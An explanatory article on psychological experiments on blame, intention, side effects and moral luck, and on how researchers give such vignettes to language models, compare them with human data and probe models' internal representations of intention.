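# Intention, side effects and moral luck in language models' judgments of blame

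## What is being tested when a model is asked who is to blame?

People usually judge how much to blame someone for a harm by what that person meant to do and could foresee. Their judgments also shift with how things turned out. Psychologists study both effects with vignettes, which are short written cases that vary one feature at a time and are followed by questions. Researchers now give the same vignettes to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether the models' answers follow the same pattern.

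One such case concerns two friends, John and Paul, who drive home equally drunk, each in his own car. John hits a pedestrian and severely injures them, while Paul gets home without incident. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) uses the pair to introduce an experiment on language models. *The Problem of Moral Luck* credits an older version, with two reckless drivers and one dead pedestrian, to the philosopher Thomas Nagel in 1979. John and Paul were equally drunk and ran the same risk, which is a reason to blame them equally, but many people blame John more. Philosophers call it moral luck when blame seems to depend on things outside the agent's control, and they disagree about whether this dependence is a mistake. A model's answer is hard to interpret without knowing how the case describes the drivers' state of mind and which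 question the model was asked.

### Intention, foresight and negligence

An agent intends a result when she aims at it, as her goal or as a means to that goal. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him, and the legal penalties are minimal. If he aims at his partner instead, ordinary people and the law agree that he did wrong and deserves punishment.

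A side effect is a result that the agent foresees but does not aim at, either as a goal or as a means. Someone who smashes a shop window to get at a fire extinguisher breaks the glass as a means. If he foresaw that the noise would wake the neighbours, waking them is a side effect, because it did not help him reach the extinguisher. Cushman and Young (2011) note that ordinary people judge harm worse when it is a necessary means to a greater good than when it is a side effect. In the best-known vignette in the field, a company chairman knows that a new program will harm the environment, and that harm is a side effect.

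Foresight is what the agent actually expected to follow from the act. An agent can be negligent without foresight, by failing to foresee or prevent a harm that he should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious people who forget to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail on both cars, but only one driver has a child in his path.

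John and Paul are harder to classify. Neither meant to injure anyone. If they knew the danger and drove anyway, the usual legal term is recklessness; if they were too drunk to think of it, negligence fits better. The story doesn't give enough detail to tell which applies, so a model that blames both men heavily may be treating them as either reckless or negligent.

Definitions also differ between studies. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. It counts an agent as having "intention" if he acted deliberately, whatever result he was aiming for, and "foreknowledge" if he knew or should have known. Separate labels record whether he could practically have prevented the outcome and whether he had a duty to. John and Paul would presumably both count as having intention and foreknowledge, since they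 chose to drive and ought to have known better. So if a model assigns more blame when "intention" is present on this benchmark, it is responding to deliberate action, which need not involve any wish to harm.

### Five questions about one act

A study can ask whether the driving was wrong, whether it was permissible, whether it caused the injury, and how much blame and punishment the driver deserves. Even the first two are different questions. Big Think reports that people often call it both wrong and permissible to pull a lever that kills one person and saves five.

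John's car injured someone and Paul's did not, so the drivers differ in what they caused, but saying this does not blame either of them. Responsibility lies between causation and blame. Yu and colleagues hold that it requires causation but involves more than causation, and that an agent can be responsible without deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related view, on which a successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed one is not, although both may be equally blameworthy. Someone who thinks John and Paul equally bad could therefore still give John a higher rating if the question uses the word "responsible".

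Cushman (2008) compared several of these questions directly in *Crime and punishment*. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility rested mainly on the agent's mental states, while blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. In one of his vignettes, described in *Moral judgment as information processing*, Jenny is welding metal beside her partner in a sculpture class. The versions vary whether she wants to burn her partner, whether she thinks the welding will do it, and whether it does. Whether the partner was burned made essentially no difference to ratings of wrongness, but it did affect blame. A model that called John's and Paul's driving equally wrong but blamed John more would thus be doing roughly what people do.

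The order of the questions can also change the answers. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, people who judged wrongness first gave more weight to intention when they then judged punishment, but the reverse order had no such effect. This is a reason to fix or shuffle the order when testing models too, since the earlier questions are part of the text a model responds to.

An outcome can also affect blame indirectly. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a "backwards inference" in which the outcome changes what people think the agent had in mind. In hindsight bias, which is closely related, people judge an outcome to have been more likely or foreseeable because they know it happened. Someone who hears about the pedestrian may conclude that John should have foreseen the danger. For this reason, one of the experiments that Almeida and colleagues repeated with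 models includes six questions: how likely the bad outcome was, how much reason the protagonist had to think it would not happen, whether he was reckless, whether he was negligent, and how much blame and punishment he deserved. If learning the outcome raises both the estimate of risk and the blame, the changed estimate may explain the extra blame, but it can't if only blame rises.

### The four cases

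Many of the experiments cross a harmful or innocent intention with a harmful or harmless outcome. *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* gives a typical story. While visiting a chemical plant with a friend, Grace puts a white substance into the friend's coffee. Depending on the version, she believes it is poison or believes it is sugar, and the friend dies or survives. The table shows the four versions with ratings of how much blame Grace deserves, from 1 (none) to 7 (the most). The ratings are invented to show the arithmetic.

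| | The friend dies | The friend does not die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grace believes it is poison | Intended harm: 7 | Attempted harm: 6 |
| Grace believes it is sugar | Accidental harm: 3 | Neither: 1 |

The effect of intention is the difference between the rows, which is 7 − 3 = 4 points when the friend dies and 6 − 1 = 5 points when she does not, an average of 4.5. The effect of outcome is the difference between the columns, which is 7 − 6 = 1 point when Grace means harm and 3 − 1 = 2 points when she does not, an average of 1.5. This imaginary respondent gives intention three times the weight of outcome but still shows an outcome effect, which is a rise in blame when the outcome is worse and the agent's intention, knowledge and conduct are the same.

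The outcome counts for more when Grace is innocent, a difference that the average doesn't show. Statisticians call this an interaction. It may reflect something about blame, or it may only reflect the limit of the scale, because a respondent who already gives 6 for the attempt can go only one point higher.

Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reports human ratings of permissibility, with higher numbers meaning more permissible: 5.86 for no harm, 3.48 for accidental harm, 2.32 for attempted harm and 1.29 for successful harm. The same arithmetic gives an average effect of about 2.9 points for intention and 1.7 for outcome. The outcome effect is larger than we would expect if outcomes barely affected judgments of permissibility. Intention still has the larger effect, as Cushman found, but the difference between permissibility and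 blame looks like one of degree.

The design has gaps. Grace's story changes her intention by changing what she believes about the powder, so she either both wants and expects her friend's death or does neither. Jenny's story separates wanting from expecting. The short version of Grace's story also leaves out whether she should have checked the powder. John and Paul belong in the lower row of the table because neither meant harm, but both were at fault before anything happened, and few people would give Paul a 1.

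### How researchers put a vignette to a model

The researcher sends the model a prompt containing the vignette, a question and a numerical scale, usually with an instruction to return only the number. Almeida and colleagues told each model that it was an artificial intelligence reacting to vignettes on psychological scales, and that it should not explain its reasoning.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then draws from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a 6 in one run and a 7 in the next, so researchers repeat it, typically 100 times per model in this study. Temperature controls how widely the draws spread. If z(i) is the model's internal score for answer i and T is the temperature, the probability of that answer is

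p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over all possible answers j.

Suppose that a model can answer only 6 or 7 and that the score for 7 is one unit higher. At a temperature of 1 the model answers 7 in about 73% of runs, at 0.5 in 88%, and at 2 in 62%. Almeida and colleagues used temperatures from 0.85 to 1.2 after a few trial runs, and they warn that the same temperature does not seem to mean the same thing in different models.

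A hundred runs of one model are therefore not much like a hundred people, because the spread among runs depends partly on a number the researcher picked, and not on differences between individuals. This affects Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation (the typical distance of answers from their average). In the hindsight experiment where each run saw one outcome, the average standard deviation was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people, so a gap of 1.5 points would give a d of 1.7 for models and 0.9 for people. A very large d for a model may therefore reflect uniform answers more than a large difference in blame, so the raw ratings are worth checking.

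Missing answers are another problem. In that experiment, GPT-4 gave 99 usable responses out of 100 and Gemini Pro gave 28. These were 2023 models, and newer ones can also reason at length before answering, which can change the result. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards anger and asked them separately about blame and punishment in cases such as a drunk-driving injury. The steering tended to raise both ratings when reasoning was switched on, as anger does in people, but in some models the effect weakened, vanished or reversed when reasoning was off.

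In a between-subjects design, each respondent sees one version of a case, e.g. only John or only Paul. In a within-subjects design, each respondent sees every version. *Which Matters More*, a study of human blame, screened its stories between subjects, assigning each of 217 people at random to one of the four cases. With a model, each fresh conversation counts as a new respondent, because ordinarily nothing carries over from other runs. For a within-subjects test, the researcher puts both versions into one conversation or includes a record of the earlier exchange. When people see both versions, the gap in blame between bad and neutral outcomes shrinks greatly. A respondent who reads about John and Paul together can notice that the cases differ only in the pedestrian. The answers of a model shown only one driver should therefore be compared with those of people who also saw only one.

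The kind of model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text, and a fine-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, for instance, was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of text, then trained on 27,540 sample questions and answers, and then trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. A base model may not respond to a vignette as a request, so the researcher words the text to make a rating the natural continuation. The researcher can then read the probability of each number directly, without repeated sampling. Giving the same cases to a base model and its fine-tuned version can show at which stage of training a pattern appears.

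### Resembling people and judging well

A vignette study can test whether a model's judgments resemble people's, and whether they respond to what matters morally. Some prompts test only the first. For example, one prompt in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) has the model imagine being an 18-year-old woman in Germany with no special training in ethics, law or psychology. The model then reads a case in which one physician reports another's false billing to a newspaper, and must give the response that this woman would give. A good answer shows that the model predicted her response, but not whether it judged the case well.

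Yu and colleagues state that they measure agreement with human judgments and do not assume that those judgments are rational. Their "human" answers come from two psychology experts, and they kept only the questions on which both gave the same rating, so the standard is narrower than human judgment in general.

A model might closely match people's moral judgments because it shares a weakness with them. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant negative details made models disapprove more of other people's behaviour, and it links this to psychological research on how minor features of a situation sway human moral judgment.

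Researchers who care about the second question distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally relevant reasons. In a *Nature* paper, the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others argue that existing tests do not establish competence (described in UAB Reporter, 2026). They propose varying both details that should affect the answer and details that should not, such as the day of the week on which someone lies. They also propose presenting each case in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open reply. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that the case against the models has gone too far. Frontier models that were asked to write marking schemes for analyses of moral cases covered 83–89%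 of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is evidence that the models can identify relevant considerations, but it does not show whether they weigh them correctly when rating blame.

The weight a model gives to intention is easier to check than the weight it gives to luck. Almost everyone agrees that a poisoner deserves more blame than someone who mistook poison for sugar, so a model that rates them alike is wrong by either standard. People disagree about whether John deserves more blame than Paul. If blaming John more is an error, a model that copies people's judgments repeats the error, and a model that blames the two men equally is right to differ from those judgments.

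## Do models call harmful side effects intentional and helpful ones not?

The story of the chairman comes from an experiment that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help", so the chairman says he doesn't care at all about helping the environment, and the program helps it.

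Knobe put the story to 78 people in a public park in Manhattan, 39 for each version. Of those who read the first version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally. In both versions the chairman foresees the result, doesn't aim at it and says he is indifferent to it, so his state of mind seems the same. The side-effect effect, which psychologists also call the Knobe effect, is the tendency to treat a foreseen side effect as intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful.

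Knobe also asked people to rate, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, and they gave much more blame for the harm than praise for the help. Since people may have strong views about companies and the environment, he ran a second experiment with 42 people about a lieutenant whose decision harms or helps his soldiers as a side effect. In this case, 77% said the lieutenant harmed the soldiers intentionally, and 30% said he helped them intentionally.

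### How well the effect holds in people

With only 39 answers per version, the margin of error is wide. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true percentages that fit such a sample, is about 67% to 91% for the harm and 13% to 38% for the help. Later studies with far more people confirmed the effect and made it look larger. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with about 4,000 people per version, as part of the Many Labs 2 replication project. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) lists the gap between the versions as 1.75 standard deviations in that project and 1.45 in Knobe's original data. Cova and colleagues, another multinational team, also replicated the effect in a 2021 paper.

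All of these studies used people who were easy to reach, such as students or visitors to a park. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) used a random sample of the German population. They gave 2,295 people a slightly shortened German version of the story, and 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% called the help intentional. None of the earlier chairman studies they compared found a higher share for the harm, and only one found a lower share for the help. The German figure for the harm is within the margin of error of Knobe's figure, but the one for the help is well below the margin of error of his.

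The German data also show that blame and praise depend on more than whether people call the side effect intentional. On a scale from 1 to 6, people gave an average of 5.18 for blame for the harm and 2.44 for praise for the help. Among those who said the chairman had acted intentionally, the averages were 5.34 for blame and 3.90 for praise. Among those who said he had not, they were 3.70 and 2.32. The gap between blame and praise is therefore about 1.4 points even between people who gave the same answer about intention. Some studies of language models measure only blame and praise, so they can find this gap without showing whether the models call either side effect intentional.

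Some groups showed the effect more strongly than others. The gap between harm and help was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other people. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues combined several such characteristics to find the extremes. For male first-generation immigrants with a religious affiliation and young children, their statistical model predicts that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% the help. For native women in managerial positions without a religious affiliation, it predicts 97% and 1%. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the exact figures could easily change in another sample. Still, human judgments of the chairman case depend somewhat on who is asked, which matters when a researcher measures how far a model departs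 from them.

The result from a single story may also come from something odd in its wording. The chairman's "I don't care", for example, can sound hostile rather than indifferent. Psychologists in Britain wrote 24 new stories for each of two experiments, and had every participant judge all 24, some with a harmful side effect and some with a helpful one. The agent in these stories said that he or she was unable to be concerned with the side effect. The 78 students in the first experiment and the 52 in the second still rated the harmful side effects as more intentional. The second experiment also varied who was affected, and students rated helping people such as imprisoned murderers as more intentional than helping people such as disabled children. Side effects that helped someone were therefore not always judged unintentional.

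Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* did not find the expected asymmetry in any of the eight harm stories and eight help stories written for the study. Each story went to 26 Iranian university students, 416 in all. The samples were small, but a gap as large as Knobe's would be hard to miss, with about 21 of 26 students calling a harm intentional and 6 of 26 calling a help intentional. The statistics are less clear, because the abstract gives one significant chi-square statistic for the harm stories and another for the help stories, and neither compares harm with help. The study also changed both the stories and the population, so it does not show which change made the difference. It is a reason not to call the effect universal, but it counts for little against the replications of the chairman case itself.

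### Four models from 2023

Almeida and colleagues gave the chairman case to OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They divided each model's 100 runs between the two versions of the case, using only one version in each run. They compared the answers with those of the people in Cova and colleagues' replication, who also saw only one version each.

GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional in every valid run and the help in none. Llama 2 showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Cramér's V allows a comparison with people's answers. It is 0 when the version makes no difference to a yes-or-no answer and 1 when the version determines the answer. V was 1.00 for the first three models and 0.39 for Llama 2. Knobe's percentages give a V of 0.59, and the German percentages give 0.83. The three models therefore exaggerated the human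 pattern, though by less than a comparison with Knobe's small sample would suggest.

Llama 2's lower figure could mean that the model was less sensitive to the difference between harm and help, or that it was sensitive to the difference but answered erratically. A model that gave the typical human answer in 39% of its runs and chose at random between the two answers in the rest would call the harm intentional about 70% of the time and the help about 30%, which also gives a V of 0.39. Distinguishing between these explanations would require other evidence, such as how often the model contradicts itself on easy questions.

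GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more blame than people did for the harm and more praise for the help, so the gap between their blame and praise ratings differed only a little from the human gap. Claude 2.1 had a much smaller gap. In the help version it always gave 3 points of praise, the midpoint of the scale, even though it answered in every one of those runs that the chairman had not helped intentionally. This resembles the answers of the Germans who praised the chairman a little for a benefit they thought unintended.

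All four models showed a significant difference between blame and praise, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 1.58 to 11.06. The largest effect size is partly because the models' answers varied so little. For blame, the average standard deviation was 0.30 for the models and 1.32 for people.

The order of the questions makes the result about intention harder to interpret. The models, like the human participants, rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved before saying whether he had acted intentionally. A model that has just given a high blame rating may be more likely to answer "yes, intentionally", because texts that blame someone heavily tend to describe the act as deliberate. People may also want to be consistent, but they do not compute each answer from a transcript of the previous ones.

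There is some evidence that earlier answers influence later ones in this way. In a different experiment, Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation and then for its moral values. When they reversed the order of the options, it called itself strongly liberal instead of strongly conservative. Its answers about values then moved somewhat towards those of human liberals but remained right-leaning overall.

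Almeida and colleagues' data suggest that the blame ratings had at most a modest effect on the answers about intention. The version of the story predicted those answers much more strongly than the rating of blame or praise did (chi-square values of 72.5 and 6.7). Claude's results fit this, since it gave moderate praise but did not call the help intentional. But neither result rules out an influence of the first question, because the word "blame" or "praise" in it already indicates which kind of case it is. A direct test would put the two questions in separate conversations, or reverse their order in half of the runs.

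### GPT-3.5 and newer models

GPT-3.5, an older model, showed almost no asymmetry between blame and praise in the chairman case. Park and colleagues ran it 520 times on each version, as part of an attempt to repeat 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies. They report its ratings of blame and praise on a seven-point scale, not whether it called the side effect intentional. It gave the maximum blame in 100% of the harm runs and the maximum praise in 99.2% of the help runs, whereas people blame the chairman heavily and praise him little.

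Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the options. GPT-3.5 still assigned the maximum blame in 94% of its answers, almost the same share as before. Its praise fell sharply, with 96.3% of runs now giving the chairman none. In the help version it had chosen the last option on the list both times, so those answers probably reflect the order of the options more than a judgment of the chairman. A researcher who used only the second order would have reported a very large human-like asymmetry that was absent under the first.

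This makes GPT-3.5's answers poor evidence for either side. The model blamed the chairman for the harm in both orders, but that is only half of the comparison. Park and colleagues also could not run the statistical test they had planned, because it needs some variation among respondents and GPT-3.5's answers were nearly all the same.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 well-known experiments, including both of Knobe's, and ran ten more recent models through them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The number of runs for each model matched the number of people in the original experiment, which for Knobe meant 78 runs on the chairman and 42 on the lieutenant. One set-up gave the model only the task. The other three told it that it was a human participant, and two of those added details such as an age and a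 gender or a whole life story. These three role-playing set-ups test a model's resemblance to people more than its own use of "intentionally".

The main score in this work is the probability that the human data and the model's data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. If π(h) is the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and π(a) is the same probability given the model's data, the basic formula is

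A = π(h)π(a) + (1 − π(h))(1 − π(a)).

The first term is the probability that both show an effect, and the second is the probability that neither does. The full version also counts an effect in the wrong direction as a disagreement. The average score over all models and studies was only about 0.40, but Knobe's study was one of the easy ones. In a check of four of the ten models, the average score on it was 0.968, and DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT OSS 120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both scored above 0.99. The side-effect effect therefore also appears in models newer than those of 2023.

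A score near 1 does not mean that a model gave 82% and 23%, however. For yes-or-no answers, Liu and colleagues first estimate how many times better the data fit a real effect than no effect, using the approximation

exp((χ² − ln n)/2),

where χ² measures how strongly the answers depend on the version and n is the number of answers. Dividing this ratio by itself plus one gives π. Suppose that a model calls the harm intentional in 27 runs out of 39 and the help in 12 out of 39, or 69% and 31%. Then χ² is about 11.5, the ratio is about 36 and π(a) is 36/37, or 0.97. Knobe's own data on the chairman put π(h) at almost exactly 1, so this model would score about 0.97. A model that answered 39 out of 39 and 0 out of 39 would score almost 1. The effect in the first model is a good deal weaker than in Knobe's participants and in the second it is much stronger, but the scores are nearly equal.

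Liu and colleagues separately score how well models match the size of the effects found in people, with 1 being a perfect match. No model scored above 0.265 in any set-up, which shows that a model can agree with people that various effects exist while getting their relative sizes badly wrong. Because the score pools all 12 studies, it doesn't show whether the newer models overstate the side-effect effect as GPT-4 did, or by how much.

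Most of the ten models are small or fast versions, and none is among the largest models released in the autumn of 2026. The results therefore don't show whether a current frontier model, especially one that reasons at length before answering, would still call the harm intentional but not the help. Training also matters, since *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found the effect weak in base models and stronger in their fine-tuned versions.

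### What one famous case can establish

The two versions of the chairman case are almost identical, and each run of a model is given only one of them, so any reliable difference in the answers must be caused by the change from harm to help. For GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, there is little doubt that this change affects how they use the word "intentionally" in this story. The order of the questions may have added to the effect, but it could only do so because the stories differed.

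It is much harder to say why the harm matters. The model may respond to the fact that damaging the environment is bad, or to the word "harm", which probably appears near words like "deliberate" and "guilty" more often than "help" does. It may treat the chairman's remark as a sign of contempt in one version and of indifference in the other. Knobe's story and the usual answers to it may also have been in the training data. Any of these would produce the same answers to the two original stories.

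Some of the human experiments suggest how to separate them. Replacing "I don't care" with a more neutral remark, as in the 24-story experiments, would reduce the role of contempt. Changing who benefits would separate the effect of the word "help" from the effect of whether the result seems good or bad. If a model's answers depend mainly on the word, they should deny that an agent intentionally helped imprisoned murderers just as firmly as they deny that an agent intentionally helped disabled children. If they depend on whether the result seems good or bad, the model should be more likely to call helping the murderers intentional, as the British students were.

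How closely a model has to match people before we say that it shows the same effect depends on how the model will be used. GPT-4's answers always matched those of the human majority. But in Germany, about one person in ten called the harm unintentional and about one in thirteen called the help intentional, while a hundred runs of GPT-4 produced neither answer. This hardly matters for predicting what most people would say about the chairman, but it is a serious defect if the model is meant to replace a sample of people, because surveys are partly meant to measure disagreement.

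Running the chairman case 10,000 times would measure very precisely how a model answers that case, but we would learn no more about other side effects than we did from the first hundred runs. That requires more stories. Liu and colleagues made a start by using the lieutenant case as well as the chairman case, but both come from the same famous paper. Research on people took years to move from one story to dozens, whereas running a model on 24 new stories in matched versions would take a few minutes.

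## Do models blame people for what they intended and foresaw?

In one case Grace tries to poison someone and fails, and in the other she accidentally kills someone with the white powder. Someone who judged only by results would condemn her for the accident but not the attempt, while someone who judged only by intentions would do the reverse.

### Attempted and accidental harm in people

People mostly condemn attempts to harm, even when they fail. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The Neural Basis of the Interaction between Theory of Mind and Moral Judgment*, had people judge Grace and similar characters while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each story came in the usual four versions, from intended harm to no harm. People condemned characters who expected to cause harm and failed, and a brain region involved in thinking about other people's beliefs responded most strongly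 to those stories. People also rated attempted harm less permissible than accidental harm in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, even though the attempts hurt nobody.

A model that judged as Cushman's participants did would rate the attempted poisoning as much more wrong than the accidental one. The gap would be smaller in its punishment ratings, which would also depend on the harm caused.

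The weight people give to intention also varies between societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, gave 322 people in ten societies stories about wrongdoing such as theft and poisoning. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and two were Western. People in all ten gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied widely, and on Yasawa in Fiji intention made little difference. Most of the human data used for comparison with models come from large industrial societies, so a model that "matches humans" on intention usually matches people in those societies.

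Testing a model on this contrast requires stories in which the agent means harm and nothing happens. SAB-Bench, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues released in October 2026, has no such stories, because all of its stories end badly. It can still be used to test whether models agree with people about agents who acted in ignorance, under orders or by accident. Yu and colleagues also looked for these distinctions inside the models.

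### Judging everyone involved in a bad outcome

In one SAB-Bench story, set during an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike and lets the platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader and the soldier under his command both know, but the platoon leader orders the strike on A anyway, and it injures the workers. The model must then rate how responsible each of the three is and how much blame each deserves, answering "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

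Five yes-or-no labels describe each person's part in a story: intention, foreknowledge, voluntariness (acting without coercion or orders), controllability (being able in practice to prevent the outcome) and obligation (having a duty to prevent it). All three men count as having intention, since each acted on purpose. The general differs from the other two in foreknowledge. The soldier and the platoon leader differ in voluntariness, because the soldier was following orders while the platoon leader was free to choose building B.

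About five-eighths of the 7,639 questions come from vignettes like this one, which Yu and colleagues built from 11 templates. In other vignettes, a car hits a cyclist during a driving test, or a diner orders a dish that gives a companion an allergic reaction. The remaining questions come from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote these posts as short neutral stories, and a second model checked them. Every story exists in Chinese and English.

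The two psychology experts who supplied the human answers agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues discarded the rest, which removed 17% of the questions about everyday life from the forum and 11% of those from the laboratory vignettes. The benchmark therefore contains fewer of the cases on which thoughtful people disagree.

Yu and colleagues tested 32 models. Grok-4.3 came closest to the experts, matching them on 58.00% of questions when responsibility and blame count equally. GPT-5-mini was best on responsibility alone (56.87%), and Grok-4.3 on blame alone (60.03%).

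The experts answered "high" to about 43% of the responsibility questions and 32% of the blame questions, so a program that always answered "high" without reading the stories would match them that often. On average, the 32 models matched the experts on 43.10% of the responsibility questions, no better than this program, and 39.82% of the blame questions. The best models did much better, especially on blame, where Grok-4.3 was 28 points ahead of the program.

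Exact agreement is a strict test, because a model can rank people correctly and still be too harsh or too lenient throughout. Suppose the experts give the general "no" blame, the soldier "low" and the platoon leader "medium", and a model answers "low", "medium" and "high". The model matches none of the experts' answers but ranks the three men perfectly. Yu and colleagues therefore also calculated a rank correlation within each vignette, which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Grok-4.3 averaged 0.702 for blame. Across all the models, exact agreement was higher for responsibility, but the ranking was better for blame. Models were thus better at judging who deserves more blame than how much each person deserves.

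Responsibility was harder to judge in stories with a chain of command. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 in stories where nobody supervised or commanded anyone else, but 0.320 in stories like the artillery exercise. Models may misjudge how far an order shifts responsibility from the person who obeys to the person who gives it. The experts also agreed less often about responsibility in these stories, so part of the difficulty may lie in the cases themselves.

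Larger models agreed with the experts more. Among the 23 open models, which have between 0.5 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the logarithm of size accounts for about 77% of the variation in exact agreement. Llama 3.1 matched the experts on 38.14% of responsibility questions in its 8-billion version and 52.40% in its 70-billion version. Newer training also improved agreement among models of similar size. Three successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored 37.77%, 42.26% and 48.43%. The large models also differ from the small ones in how their developers trained them, so the trend with size may partly reflect training.

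Asking models to reason step by step raised average agreement slightly, from 40.45% when they answered directly to 43.13%. Telling them to consider intention, foreknowledge and the other three dimensions by name gave 41.93%, so listing the dimensions was no better than a general request to reason.

The scores also differ with the agent's intention, but they do not show how much weight models give it. GPT-5-mini matched the experts on blame in 54.33% of questions about people who had acted deliberately, but only 33.13% of questions about people who had not. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters matched them in 44.87% and 10.78%, while guessing at random among four answers would give 25%. A model that blamed people heavily whatever they had done would produce this pattern, but agreement scores do not show whether the wrong answers were too harsh or too lenient. Grok-4.3 did slightly better when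 the agent had not acted deliberately, so not all models have this weakness.

### Reading intention inside a model

A model could agree with the experts without representing intention, for example by reacting to alarming words. To check, Yu and colleagues examined the internal states of five small models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters: one from DeepSeek, two Llamas and two Qwens.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which the following layers use. Yu and colleagues had each model reason about a story step by step, and recorded the hidden states at the moment when it was about to produce its answer. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the person in the story had acted deliberately. The probe estimates the probability of a "yes" as

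p = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the function σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. To calculate w · z, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the results. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1 and 0.5, and the weights were 2 and −1, the sum would be 1.5. With b at zero, the probe would give a probability of about 82% that the person acted deliberately.

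Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant but leaves the model unchanged. For the vignettes, Yu and colleagues trained the probe on seven types of event, such as traffic accidents and drownings, and tested it on the eighth, so that it could not succeed by memorising the details of an event. They trained a separate probe for each dimension and each layer. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases. Guessing would score 50%.

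Most probes in the middle and later layers scored above 50%. Intention and obligation were easiest to read, with scores approaching 90% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder to read, particularly in the two smallest models.

A good score doesn't prove that the probe has found intention, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything. Yu and colleagues ran three controls:

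- They shuffled the training labels, so that "deliberate" no longer went with the right stories. Scores fell to about 50%, which means that the original probes had found a real link between the hidden states and the labels.
- They compressed each hidden state at random to 64 numbers. The original probes generally did better, so the compression had lost some of the useful information.
- They replaced the hidden states with counts of short letter sequences in the story. In the three larger models the original probes did better at most layers, which suggests that they used more than the wording. In the two smallest models this was less consistent.

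Information can be present in a model without affecting its answers. To find out whether it does, Yu and colleagues changed the hidden states and watched what happened. The weights of a probe define a direction, and moving a hidden state in that direction makes the probe more confident that the person acted deliberately. They first removed from this direction whatever the probes for the other dimensions could account for, then scaled it to a length of 1. If h is the original hidden state and v is this direction, the new state is

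h′ = h + αv or h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. The main tests used a strength of 8. The model then produced its answer from the altered state. Adding the direction should make the judgment harsher, and subtracting it should make the judgment milder.

In their test, if the model's original answer was "medium" or "low", the judgment had to rise when they added the direction and fall when they subtracted it. An answer of "no" could only rise and an answer of "high" could only fall, so they tested only that change. An unchanged answer counted as a failure. The altered answers also had to do better than those from two other changes of equal size, one in a random direction and one in a direction from a probe with shuffled labels. A dimension passed at a given layer only if more than half of the questions succeeded in every comparison, with strong statistical evidence in each.

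Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at about 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. At the 60% point, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, dimension and question passed, compared with six at the 20% point and nine at the last layer. Changing foreknowledge affected judgments of both responsibility and blame in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed at only a few isolated layers.

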